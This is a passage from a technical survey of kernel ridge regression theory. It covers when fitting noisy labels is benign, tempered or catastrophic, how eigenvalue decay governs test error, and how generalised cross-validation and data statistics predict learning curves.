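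The theory assumes that noise shrinks at the same rate as the unlearned part of the target as n grows, because a fixed amount of noise would eventually dominate the error and make zero ridge a poor choice. This assumption is odd because a dataset's label noise does not depend on how many examples one uses. Its justification is empirical, since the ridgeless test errors kept falling as a power of n without levelling off, so the labels contained too little noise to matter at these sample sizes.

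## When fitting noisy labels exactly does harm

Fitting every training label did no harm on the image datasets because their labels contain so little noise. If the noise has a fixed variance ε², ridgeless regression keeps fitting it however many training examples there are. The test error includes the noise in the test labels, so no method can bring it below ε², the noise floor. The important quantity is how far above this floor the error ends up.

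Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguished three outcomes of overfitting as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the test error falls to the noise floor, tempered if it settles at a finite value above the floor, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the classifier does no better than random guessing.

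Predicting the label of the nearest training point gives tempered overfitting, because the copied label brings its own noise and the error settles at 2ε². Fitting a polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every training point gives catastrophic overfitting. Overfitting can also be benign, even in a fixed number of dimensions d. One method predicts a weighted average of the training labels, where each weight is one over the distance between the training point and the test point, raised to the power β. This average passes through every training label. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) restates the known result that this method is benign when β equals d.

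Training error is not enough to determine whether fitting noisy labels does harm. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five methods on a synthetic two-class task with noisy labels and 4,096 training examples. All five fitted 99.9% of the training labels, but a random forest's error rate on new inputs was 0.5 percentage points above the best possible, while nearest neighbour's was 12.5 points above it. Nikolaou's explanation is that all such methods store the same amount of label noise but differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs.

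### Why the decay of the eigenvalues decides the outcome

As n grows, κ falls to zero and the bias, including test noise, shrinks to ε². The test error therefore approaches ε² times the limit of the overfitting coefficient E₀, regardless of the target.

Differentiating the equation for κ gives a simple expression for this coefficient:

E₀ = −d(ln κ)/d(ln n).

If n grows by 1%, κ falls by about E₀%, which is 1.92% in the 1,600-mode example with 400 training examples. The outcome therefore depends on how fast κ falls, which depends on the eigenvalues.

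| Eigenvalues λᵢ | Ridge | κ at large n, roughly | E₀ at large n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with a finite sum | Fixed δ > 0 | δ/n | Tends to 1 | Benign |
| 1/(i ln² i) | 0 | 1/(n ln n) | Tends to 1 | Benign |
| i⁻ᵇ, with b > 1 | 0 | n⁻ᵇ | b | Tempered |
| i^(−ln i) | 0 | n^(−ln n) | 2 ln n | Catastrophic |
| e⁻ⁱ | 0 | e⁻ⁿ | n | Catastrophic |

When the kernel's eigenvalues fall slowly, the many modes that regression has not learned act as a ridge and keep κ from becoming small. Regression fits the labels with roughly n modes when the eigenvalues fall fast, and the remaining modes can absorb almost none of the noise.

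Mallinar and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign with a fixed positive ridge δ, or with eigenvalues 1/(i lnᵃ i) for any a above 1. With no ridge, the test error tends to bε² if the eigenvalues are i⁻ᵇ (they write α for b), and diverges if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−ln i). The theorem assumes Gaussian features, infinitely many positive eigenvalues and a target with no weight in modes that the kernel cannot learn.

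Without a ridge, overfitting is benign only if the kernel's eigenvalues decay very slowly, and Mallinar and colleagues knew of no common kernel with such slow decay in a finite number of dimensions. Even with eigenvalues 1/(i ln² i), which do decay slowly enough, the formula predicts a test error 8% to 9% above the noise floor at a million examples and about 5% above it at a billion.

### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

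The Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x'|/w) for some width w, has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. So does the NTK of a fully connected network with the activation max(z, 0), known as ReLU. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of both kernels fall with exponent

b = (d + 1)/d,

so the test error tends to (1 + 1/d)ε². It is twice the noise floor in one dimension, 50% above it in two and 10% above it in ten. Here d counts the directions in which the data vary, which for images may be far fewer than the number of pixels.

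On a circle (d = 1), this agrees with the 1/m² decay of the NTK's eigenvalues. The kernel for training only the last layer has b = 4 on the circle, so the theorem predicts an error of four times the noise floor, compared with twice for the NTK.

The Laplace kernel in one dimension also allows a direct check of the theorem. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, compare the fitted function to a rope hanging from nails at the training points. With many points, the function is nearly straight between neighbouring points. The noise in the prediction then has variance ε² at a training point and ε²/2 midway between two, and averages 2ε²/3 over the gap. Adding the test label's own noise variance, ε², gives a true limit of 5ε²/3, while the theorem gives 2ε². The theorem predicts the right category but overstates the excess by half, because sines and cosines on a line do not behave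 like independent Gaussian variables.

The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall roughly as exp(−i^(2/d)), which is faster than any power, so ridgeless regression with this kernel is catastrophic: its error diverges as n grows. The divergence can be very slow, however. If the eigenvalues followed this decay exactly, E₀ would be about (2/d)n^(2/d) at large n. The error would then reach ten times the noise floor with about ten examples in two dimensions, but only with about 300 million in ten dimensions. On MNIST, Cui and colleagues measured b = 1.65 for a Gaussian kernel. Over the range where that power law holds, noise raises the error to 65% above the noise floor, and the error does not diverge.

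Mallinar and colleagues tested all three outcomes on labels of pure noise, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. As the sample size increased, the error fell towards zero for a Gaussian kernel with ridge δ = 0.1, levelled off for a ridgeless Laplace kernel and eventually grew for a ridgeless Gaussian kernel. Increasing the input dimension lowered the ridgeless Gaussian kernel's error at a given sample size and delayed its growth. Mallinar and colleagues also note that, with a suitable activation function, a wide network can have almost any kernel on the sphere as its NTK, so some wide networks should overfit catastrophically.

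### What changes when the dimension grows

Bartlett and colleagues introduced the term "benign overfitting" in 2020, in a paper on linear regression. Most of their results let the dimension d grow with the sample size n. Liang and Rakhlin's 2018 analysis of ridgeless kernel regression also relied on high dimension, with n comparable to d, as Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) point out in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*.

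In high dimension, there are many weak modes over which regression can spread the noise. Suppose 50 modes have eigenvalue 1 and 20,000 have eigenvalue 1/20,000, and there are 1,000 examples. Regression learns the 50 strong modes almost fully and each weak one by less than 5%. The squared learnabilities add up to only 95, so E₀ is 1.105. If the number of weak modes grows faster than n and the number of strong ones grows more slowly, E₀ tends to 1. This cannot happen when the eigenvalues follow a fixed power law, because the number of partly learned modes then grows in proportion to n.

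In the earlier example with inputs on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the linear modes are the strong ones and the higher-degree modes are the weak ones. With about 31,600 examples, E₀ is at most about 1.1.

Barzilai and Shamir (2024), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that this kind of overfitting is benign without assuming Gaussian features. If n grows as d^τ, where τ is not a whole number, the error due to noise tends to zero. It falls fastest when τ is halfway between two whole numbers, for example n = d^1.5. The total error reaches the floor only if the target has no weight in the degrees that the regression has not yet learned.

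The two sets of results are compatible because they take different limits. Mallinar and colleagues argue that a fixed dimension is more realistic, since collecting more examples does not increase their dimension. That is a good reason to prefer their limit for a given task, but a real dataset is finite. If its dimension is high, it may lie on a plateau where noise adds very little error, with far fewer examples than the fixed-dimension limit needs to apply.

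### Effective rank

The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues left gaps between its cases. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, filled them for kernels whose eigenvalues do not change with n, again assuming Gaussian features. They used a measure that Bartlett and colleagues had introduced, the effective rank of the modes beyond the first k:

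r_k = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁.

r_k equals the number of remaining modes if their eigenvalues are all equal, and is close to 1 if they fall steeply. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive finite number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For eigenvalues i⁻ᵇ, the sum in the numerator of r_k is about k^(1−b)/(b − 1), so k/r_k tends to b − 1, which is the excess error in units of ε².

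A second effective rank, R_k, is the square of the same sum divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It gives a bound at any sample size. For every k below n with R_k above n,

E₀ ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)²(1 − n/R_k)].

In the example with 50 strong modes, k = 50 and R_k = 20,000, so the bound is 1.17, while the actual value is 1.105. Overfitting is therefore nearly benign whenever removing a number of modes that is small compared with n leaves a remainder whose effective rank is much larger than n. This condition also applies when the eigenvalues change with n, as they do when the dimension grows with n.

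Zhou and colleagues also compare the ridgeless error with the error at the best ridge, rather than with the noise floor. For any target, the ridgeless error is at most E₀ times the error with the best non-negative δ, because a ridge can only increase the bias and the ridgeless error is exactly E₀ times its own bias. The bound separates the harm done by fitting noise from the difficulty of the target. In the 1,600-mode example with noise variance 0.25 and a target in a strong mode, the ridgeless error was about 1.3 times the best, below the bound of 1.92.

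### Results without Gaussian features

Theorems that do not assume Gaussian features also rule out benign overfitting for common kernels in fixed dimension. Rakhlin and Zhai proved this for the Laplace kernel. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole et al., 2022) extended the result to a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian kernel, even if the kernel's width is adapted to the data.

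Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved a more general version with a geometric argument. They measured complexity by a Sobolev norm, which is large when a function's derivatives are large, and considered any function that fits all the labels with a norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Such a function cannot change abruptly near a wrong label, so it stays wrong throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. With n points in a fixed dimension, each neighbourhood has a volume of order 1/n, and a fixed fraction of the points have substantially wrong labels, so the neighbourhoods together fill a fixed share of the space however large n is. The proof covers a limited range of smoothness, and its lower bound does not distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting.

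This harm comes from fitting noise with a kernel too smooth to keep the errors local. Exact fitting does not have to cause it, since the ridge solution plus the noise function from the second reading of δ also passes through every label.

It is harder to prove that overfitting is tempered. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) replaced Gaussian features with independent features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. With power-law eigenvalues, the error against the true target stayed between two positive constants, and with exponential eigenvalues it grew at least in proportion to n. But the eigenmodes of a real kernel are not independent, because they are all functions of the same input. This dependence can make the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix much smaller than the theory assumes, so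 that fitting noise requires much larger coefficients. This could explain why noise did growing harm with the ReLU NTK but not with the Laplace kernel in the ridgeless experiments mentioned earlier, on inputs spread over a disc, although both kernels have power-law eigenvalues.

This is a difficulty for the theorem of Mallinar and colleagues, since the ReLU NTK is the kernel that connects it to neural networks. Barzilai and Shamir's bound does not settle the question. They proved that, for the Laplace kernel or the ReLU NTK on a d-dimensional sphere, the error due to noise is at most about ε²n^(2/d), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million examples, n^(2/d) is only 1.3 in 100 dimensions, but it is 16 in ten dimensions, far above the predicted excess of 0.1. Tempered overfitting is therefore well supported in high dimension, but in two or three dimensions whether overfitting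 is tempered depends on the kernel and on where the inputs lie.

### Networks trained on flipped labels

Mallinar and colleagues also trained a large residual network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, after flipping a fraction of the training labels. They trained it until it fitted all the labels, and repeated this with progressively larger training sets. The error on correctly labelled test images rose with the fraction of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The same happened with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and with a small fully connected network on a synthetic task in which the correct answer was always the same.

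Residual networks trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in SVHN approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels, if training was stopped at the best point. With full training, their test error soon levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the fraction of labels flipped. In a regression task with noisy labels, a fully connected network's test error came close to the noise floor early in training, then began to rise once the training error fell below the noise variance.

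These results match the kernel theory, in which ReLU NTKs are tempered and early stopping acts as a ridge, but this is weak evidence that the theory explains them. "Tempered" covers any limiting test error between the noise floor and random guessing, and nearest-neighbour prediction is also tempered, though it doesn't resemble a wide network. The experiments also used datasets of moderate size, so the test errors they reached may not be the limits for large datasets.

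Predicting the amount of harm is a stricter test of the kernel model, and its prediction can be far off. In the networks, the test error approached the fraction of flipped labels, so flipping 20% of the labels led to about 20% errors. Suppose instead that kernel regression with b = 1.1 fits labels of ±1, with 20% flipped, and the sign of its prediction gives the class. On a large dataset, its predictions average 0.6 times the correct label and have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With Gaussian features, the sign is then wrong less than 1% of the time. An error of 20% would require b ≈ 1.8, the value for inputs that vary in little more than one dimension. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification is more sensitive to noise than regression, but they don't explain why the networks' test error approaches the fraction of flipped labels.

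Theorems about small networks show a similar dependence on dimension. Kornowski and colleagues, as cited by Karhadkar and colleagues, studied two-layer networks trained on a constant target with flipped labels and found that overfitting was benign when the dimension exceeded roughly n² ln n, but only tempered in one dimension. For deep networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error bound that stops falling at a level proportional to the fraction of corrupted labels. This is consistent with tempered overfitting but does not prove it, because the true error could be lower than the bound.

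A recent experiment suggests that early stopping helps less in large, deep networks than in small or shallow ones. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, and in a model with fixed random features, the test error on cats and dogs rose late in training as the model fitted the cars. In large, deep convolutional networks it hardly rose, and the lowest test error came after the network had fitted every random label. The same pattern appeared when they gave random labels to cats and dogs instead of cars, and when they used standard training methods such as data augmentation.

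This contrasts with the large benefit of early stopping on SVHN, but it does not show that overfitting in these networks is benign. The experiment compares different points in training at one sample size, whereas the three categories describe what happens as the sample size grows. A network's test error could stay well above the noise floor throughout training and still be lowest at the end.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same behaviour in a solvable kernel model. The inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, n grows in proportion to d, and the labels follow a linear rule except for a fraction q that are random. The kernel then acts like a linear kernel plus a built-in ridge from its nonlinear part. Let s be the size of this ridge relative to the linear part. Early stopping lowers the error only if

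s < π/(2(1 − q)²) − 1.

With 20% random labels, the threshold is 1.45. A kernel with this value does best when it fits every label, and no other kernel in the family achieves a lower error at any point in training. Above the threshold, early stopping does not help either, but the final error is higher because the built-in ridge is too strong. The model has a fixed kernel, so it cannot explain how a deep network could reach a similar balance through training.

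## How well the formula predicts results on real data

Canatar et al., Cui et al. and Simon et al. each found that the test-error formula closely matched errors measured on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is surprising because the formula's derivation makes a false assumption about the data.

These results support the claim that the formula predicts the error of kernel regression, but whether kernel regression predicts the error of neural networks is a separate question. Even if the formula gave a kernel's error to three decimal places, a network that had that kernel at the start of training could end up with a much lower or much higher error.

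### The Gaussian-features assumption

The assumption is that the eigenmodes' values at the training inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. Independence is realistic between training inputs, but not between modes. On a circle, for example, two of the modes are φ = √2 cos θ and ψ = √2 cos 2θ. They are uncorrelated, but ψ = √2(φ² − 1), so φ determines ψ. The modes also aren't Gaussian, because their absolute values never exceed √2, while a standard Gaussian variable's does about 16% of the time.

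The formula can still be accurate despite this because it depends on the modes only through sums over many of them. The simplest such sum is K(x, x) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)². With Gaussian modes, it stays close to Σᵢ λᵢ as long as no small group of modes dominates. With the true modes on the circle, which depend on each other completely, it equals Σᵢ λᵢ exactly, because the squares of each sine and its matching cosine add up to a constant.

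Simon and colleagues compare this to the central limit theorem. Many properties of large random matrices depend only on the means and variances of their entries, so they can be calculated as if the entries were Gaussian. Their derivation requires only a symmetric distribution and a few sums that stay close to their averages. They say they know of no satisfying explanation for why this works with realistic kernels.

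### Proofs without Gaussian features

*Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) proved the formula for features that are either independent, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, or dependent but satisfy a concentration condition. The number of features can be infinite. Earlier theorems mostly required it to grow in proportion to the number of examples, but someone with one dataset of 1,000 examples and 50 features cannot tell which limit applies.

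Their bounds are also relative. They guarantee that the true error is within a small percentage of the predicted error, so the bounds remain informative as the error shrinks to zero.

The theorem's concentration condition excludes most nonlinear kernels on the sphere. The theorem also requires the target to be smooth enough that Σᵢ vᵢ²/λᵢ² is finite. For power laws, this means that the source parameter r must be above 1, but Cui and colleagues measured values of 0.15 and 0.097 on MNIST.

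Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. They split the modes into strong and weak groups. For the strong modes, they require weighted sums of products of modes, evaluated at a single input, to stay close enough to their averages. For the weak modes, they require the combined contribution to the kernel matrix to be close to a multiple of the identity, so these modes act as an additional ridge. The target can be almost any function with a finite mean square.

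They checked these conditions for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the relative error of the formula is then at most

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

where ℓ is the whole number closest to ln n/ln d and is at least 1. The worst case is a sample size halfway between two powers of d on a logarithmic scale, where the bound is about d^(−1/4). For d = 24 that is 0.45, which is not much of a guarantee. Yet in simulations with d = 24 and up to 20,000 examples, the measured errors agreed with the formula very well, even for learning curves with several peaks.

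The same was true of ridgeless regression on MNIST with three kernels, one of them the NTK of a five-layer network. Nobody has shown that MNIST satisfies the theorem's conditions. Some such conditions are necessary because, as Misiakiewicz and Saeed note, one can easily construct kernels whose test error varies between training sets at every sample size.

The general bound contains a factor that grows as (δ + S)⁻⁶, where S is the sum of the weak eigenvalues. In high dimension, S stays large. With power-law eigenvalues and no ridge, S shrinks to zero as n grows, and the bound becomes useless for exponents like the 1.2 and 1.65 measured on MNIST. The theorem therefore does not cover ridgeless regression with a fixed power law.

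Conditions on eigenmodes are hard to check, so conditions on the inputs would be better. Pandit, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime*, give such conditions for n of order d². The inputs can vary more in some directions than in others, but they must be linear combinations of independent variables whose first eight moments match those of a Gaussian. The paper shows that the kernel matrix is then close to that of a quadratic kernel plus a ridge, and derives the test error from this simpler matrix.

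The proof for the test error also requires a purely quadratic target, with coefficients that are either random or proportional to the entries of the data's covariance matrix, and a kernel whose Taylor series has no linear or cubic term. The proven bound on the difference between the two matrices shrinks only as d^(−1/12), which is 0.56 for d = 1,000, although the difference shrank much faster in simulations. Pandit and colleagues expect the result to hold for quadratic targets with a linear part too, and their simulations support this, but they could not prove it.

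### Where the formula fails

*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) describes a simple problem for which the formula gives the wrong exponent. The inputs are real numbers, and the target is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The density of inputs near zero is proportional to |x|^χ, so if χ is positive, examples are scarce near the boundary between the classes. The labels have no noise, and the method is ridgeless regression with the Laplace kernel.

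If the kernel is wide, the fitted function is a straight line between each pair of neighbouring training points. It is therefore correct everywhere except in the gap between the last negative example and the first positive one. On average, this gap contains a share of the inputs proportional to 1/n, so the test error falls as 1/n for every χ. The formula instead predicts an exponent of 2(1 + χ)/(2 + χ), which is 4/3 for χ = 1. For 100 times as much data, it predicts that the error falls by a factor of 464, but the actual factor is 100.

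The formula fails because the error depends on the positions of just two training points. These positions vary between training sets however large n is, so no sum over many points averages the variation out. The same problem appears in the eigenmodes, which all take large values near the boundary, so the sums that the derivation replaces with averages are unusually large there.

A ridge fixes this by smoothing the jump over a wider interval. Once the interval contains many training points, the fitted function no longer depends on any particular two of them, and the formula works again. In d dimensions, where only one coordinate determines the class, Tomasini and colleagues estimate that this happens when δ is well above a threshold proportional to n^(−1/(d+χ)). The threshold falls as n grows, so for any fixed positive ridge the formula becomes accurate once n is large enough.

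The failure also fades with dimension. The table gives the exponents of the ridgeless learning curve for χ = 1.

| Dimension | Actual exponent | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |
| 35 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |

Tomasini and colleagues proved the result in one dimension. The other exponents come from scaling arguments, which they checked by simulation in two dimensions.

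They then divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and found that their model, with d = 35 and χ = 1.5, fitted the effect of the ridge on test error well. Near the class boundary, functions fitted with a very small ridge still varied substantially from one training set to another, and 100 times as much data only halved this variation. Image data therefore have the property that makes the formula fail in one dimension. At these values of d and χ, however, the two exponents are 0.0685 and 0.0686, which are too close to distinguish by experiment.

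### Estimating the test error from the training data

Using the formula requires knowing the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which depend on the whole data distribution. In the MNIST experiment above, Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated them from 25,000 images to predict errors for training sets of up to 20,000. This is a fair test of the formula, but predicting errors this way has little practical use, since anyone with that much data could measure the error directly.

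A different route needs only the training set. By the formula, the training error is (δ/(nκ))² times the test error. The training error is easy to measure, so the only unknown is κ, which the conservation law supplies. On any training set, the total learnability is the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, which equals n − δ tr[(K + δI)⁻¹]. By the equation for κ, it should also equal n − δ/κ. Hence

κ ≈ 1/tr[(K + δI)⁻¹].

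The errors at the training points are δ times the coefficients c = (K + δI)⁻¹y, so the mean squared training error is δ²|c|²/n. Dividing this by (δ/(nκ))² gives the estimate

n|c|² / (tr[(K + δI)⁻¹])².

The ridge parameter cancels, so the estimate still makes sense at δ = 0, where the training error is zero and is uninformative by itself.

Craven and Wahba introduced this expression in 1978 as generalised cross-validation (GCV). They obtained it by modifying leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each training point in turn, refits the function and measures the error at the removed point. For kernel ridge regression, one can calculate this error without refitting, by dividing the coefficient cᵢ by the ith diagonal entry of (K + δI)⁻¹. GCV replaces each diagonal entry with their average. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues derived the same expression in 2020 from the Gaussian-features assumption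 and called it the kernel alignment risk estimator.

In the two-point example, with labels 1 and 0 and a kernel value of 0.5 between the points, the estimate equals the mean squared error from training on one point and predicting the other. Without a ridge, the coefficients are 1.333 and −0.667, so |c|² = 2.22. The trace of K⁻¹ is 2.67, and the estimate is 2 × 2.22/2.67² = 0.625. Trained only on the point labelled 0, the regression predicts 0 at the other point, an error of 1. Trained only on the point labelled 1, it predicts 0.5 at the other point, an error of 0.5. The mean of the squared errors is also 0.625. The match is exact because the two diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal.

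Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under their conditions, GCV is close to the true test error for all ridge parameters from zero up to some maximum at once. One can therefore choose δ by minimising GCV and end up with nearly the lowest possible error. Pandit and colleagues proved that GCV converges to the true error in their setting as well, for random targets. (One can also adjust the kernel itself to lower the estimate.)

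GCV can also fail in low dimension. In the one-dimensional problem of Tomasini and colleagues, it works when the ridge is large but fails below the same ridge threshold as the formula. This may be because GCV divides every training residual by the average diagonal entry, whereas leave-one-out divides each residual by that point's own entry. Where examples are scarce, each training point is far from its neighbours and its entry is smaller than average, so GCV underestimates the error. In this problem examples are scarce at the boundary, where nearly all the error is.

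### Tests on kernels from real networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on kernels much closer to practice than those of infinitely wide networks. They took residual networks with 18 to 101 layers and computed the NTK from each network's actual gradients. Some networks had random weights, while others were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new random output layer. They used these fixed kernels for ridge regression on five image datasets and compared GCV's estimates with the measured test error over a wide range of sample sizes and ridge parameters.

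More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were almost perfect with a large ridge and slightly worse with a small one, and for a given δ they tended to improve as the training set grew.

Wei and colleagues also tried two older kinds of estimate. One uses the norm of the fitted function divided by √n, as many classical bounds do. The other uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix but treats the target as random, with no preference for any direction in feature space. They fitted its two free parameters, a signal strength and a noise level, to the measured test errors, which gave it an unfair advantage. The first three columns of numbers give the correlation of each estimate with the measured error. The last two give the exponent with which the error falls as n grows, using the best ridge at each sample size.

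| Dataset and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Norm | Measured exponent | Exponent from GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – |
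| Food-101, 101 layers, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and the last two datasets contain photographs of flowers and dishes. Flowers-102 was too small to estimate an exponent from.

In every case, the norm grows faster than √n as examples are added, while the test error falls, so a bound based on the norm gets worse as the model gets better. The eigenvalues alone predict the test error reasonably well on some datasets but fail completely on Fashion-MNIST. They don't capture how the target is spread over the modes, whereas GCV accounts for this through the labels.

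The same omission matters for explaining why pretraining helps. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that pretraining made the kernel's eigenvalues decay more slowly, lowering the decay exponent b from about 1.54 to 1.27, although one might expect a pretrained network to have a simpler kernel with a few strong modes and a fast decay. Pretraining also raised s, the rate at which the target's remaining weight shrinks from mode to mode, from 0.07 to 0.18. In the power-law theory without noise, s is also the exponent of the learning curve, and the measured exponents were close to it, at 0.059 for the random kernel and 0.162 for the pretrained one. At these measured exponents, halving the error takes about 70 times as much data with the pretrained kernel and more than 100,000 times as much with the random one.

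These experimental results are better evidence for GCV than the theorem that Wei and colleagues offer in support of it. The theorem assumes that the kernel matrix obeys a standard law of random matrix theory, which they could check only indirectly on real data. Its error bound is of order √n/δ, so it is uninformative when the ridge is very small.

These results are evidence about kernels, however. Ordinary training of the whole pretrained network on CIFAR-100 gave a classification error of 15.9%, compared with 19.0% for regression with its NTK. GCV predicts how well the kernel performs, but it does not predict this difference.

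### From raw data to a learning curve

GCV estimates the error at the current sample size, but it doesn't explain why a dataset is easy or hard for a kernel. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (October 2025) gives an approximate expression for the eigenvalues and eigenmodes of rotation-invariant kernels. The only information the expression uses from the images is their covariance matrix.

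The one-dimensional case shows where the expression comes from. Let x be Gaussian with mean zero and variance γ, and take the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x')²/(2σ²)), with a width σ much larger than the spread of the data. Up to a factor close to 1, the features of this kernel are

1, x/σ, x²/(√2 σ²), x³/(√6 σ³), …

and each is much smaller than the one before. The constant is by far the largest, so the first eigenmode is nearly constant, with an eigenvalue near 1. The next is x/√γ, with an eigenvalue near γ/σ². The third should be x², but x² has a positive average and so is not orthogonal to the constant. Subtracting the average and rescaling gives (x²/γ − 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue near (γ/σ²)². Continuing in this way produces the Hermite polynomials, and the polynomial of degree ℓ has an eigenvalue of about (γ/σ²)^ℓ.

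In more dimensions, let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, and let z₁, z₂, … be the coordinates in these directions, rescaled to variance 1. Each eigenmode is a product of Hermite polynomials, one in each coordinate, with degrees α₁, α₂, …. Its eigenvalue is

λ = c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …,

where ℓ = α₁ + α₂ + … is the total degree. The numbers c_ℓ come from the kernel. If one writes it as Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!)(x · x')^ℓ for inputs whose length is the root-mean-square length of the data, they are the coefficients of this series.

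Suppose the kernel is Gaussian with γ₁ = 0.1σ² and γ₂ = 0.02σ². Relative to the constant mode, the eigenvalues are 0.1 for z₁, 0.02 for z₂, 0.01 for the quadratic mode in z₁, 0.001 for the cubic mode in z₁ and 0.0004 for the quadratic mode in z₂. Regression therefore learns a cubic function of z₁ before a quadratic function of z₂. Networks that learn features follow much the same order during training, but that is evidence for the other claim.

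The paper calls its expression the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz and proves it for Gaussian data in two limits. One theorem covers the Gaussian kernel as its width goes to infinity. The other covers kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs, if each c_ℓ₊₁ is at most a small fraction of c_ℓ. The approximation becomes exact as that fraction goes to zero. The kernel tends to a constant in both limits, but the theorems are not trivial because they also give the relative sizes of the other eigenvalues. Only those relative sizes matter after regression has learned the constant mode, which happens almost at once.

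Predicting a learning curve also requires the target's coefficients. If the data were exactly Gaussian, averaging the product of the labels and each polynomial would give that polynomial's coefficient. On real images the polynomials are not quite orthogonal, so this method counts some of the target's weight more than once. Orthogonalising the sampled polynomials one at a time, in order of increasing degree, before taking the averages corrects this. The same coefficients work for all kernels. The test-error formula then gives the whole curve from these coefficients and the approximate eigenvalues, without requiring a kernel matrix.

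The predicted curves closely matched measured ones for several kernels on SVHN and on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. Some of these tasks used the real labels, grouped into two classes. On ImageNet, the method predicted how many examples regression needs to learn various polynomials of the images, including the constant factors, which is a harder test than matching an exponent. However, polynomials of the inputs are the targets that suit the method best.

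The method's predictions rely on two separate approximations, that the data are roughly Gaussian and that the features are Gaussian. The second does not follow from the first, because even if z is exactly Gaussian, the feature z² − 1 is not, and z determines its value.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* also reports when the ansatz fails. The first condition for it to work is that the coefficients c_ℓ fall fast enough that γ₁c_ℓ₊₁ is much smaller than c_ℓ. The Gaussian kernel in one dimension, whose exact eigenvalues are known, shows the importance of this condition.

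| σ²/γ | Degree | Eigenvalue from the ansatz | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.00990 | 0.00971 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0000990 | 0.0000952 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0905 | 0.0769 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.00905 | 0.00645 |

The ansatz is off by 2% and 4% with the wider kernel. With the narrower kernel, it overstates the second eigenvalue by 40%, and the error grows with the degree.

The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK also require high-dimensional data. Because they have sharp peaks, they resemble a function of the inner product only if all inputs have nearly the same length. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of the squared length is 2/D, where D = (Σᵢ γᵢ)²/Σᵢ γᵢ² is the effective dimension. With D = 100, the squared length typically varies by 14%. As D falls, the ansatz becomes less accurate for these two kernels, but it still works in low dimension for the smooth Gaussian kernel.

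Finally, the data must be close enough to Gaussian. Predictions matched results best on CIFAR images and got steadily worse on SVHN, MNIST and tabular data, so the method works better on more complicated datasets. The errors on MNIST come from the approximate eigenvalues. When Misiakiewicz and Saeed instead estimated the eigenvalues numerically from the images, the test-error formula also worked on MNIST.

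## What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

In the CIFAR-100 comparison, a network trained in the usual way had a lower error than regression with its own NTK. The usual explanation is that the network learned features suited to the task, which a model with a fixed kernel cannot do. This explanation is useful only if networks learn some targets much faster than fixed kernels do, and if practical tasks resemble those targets.

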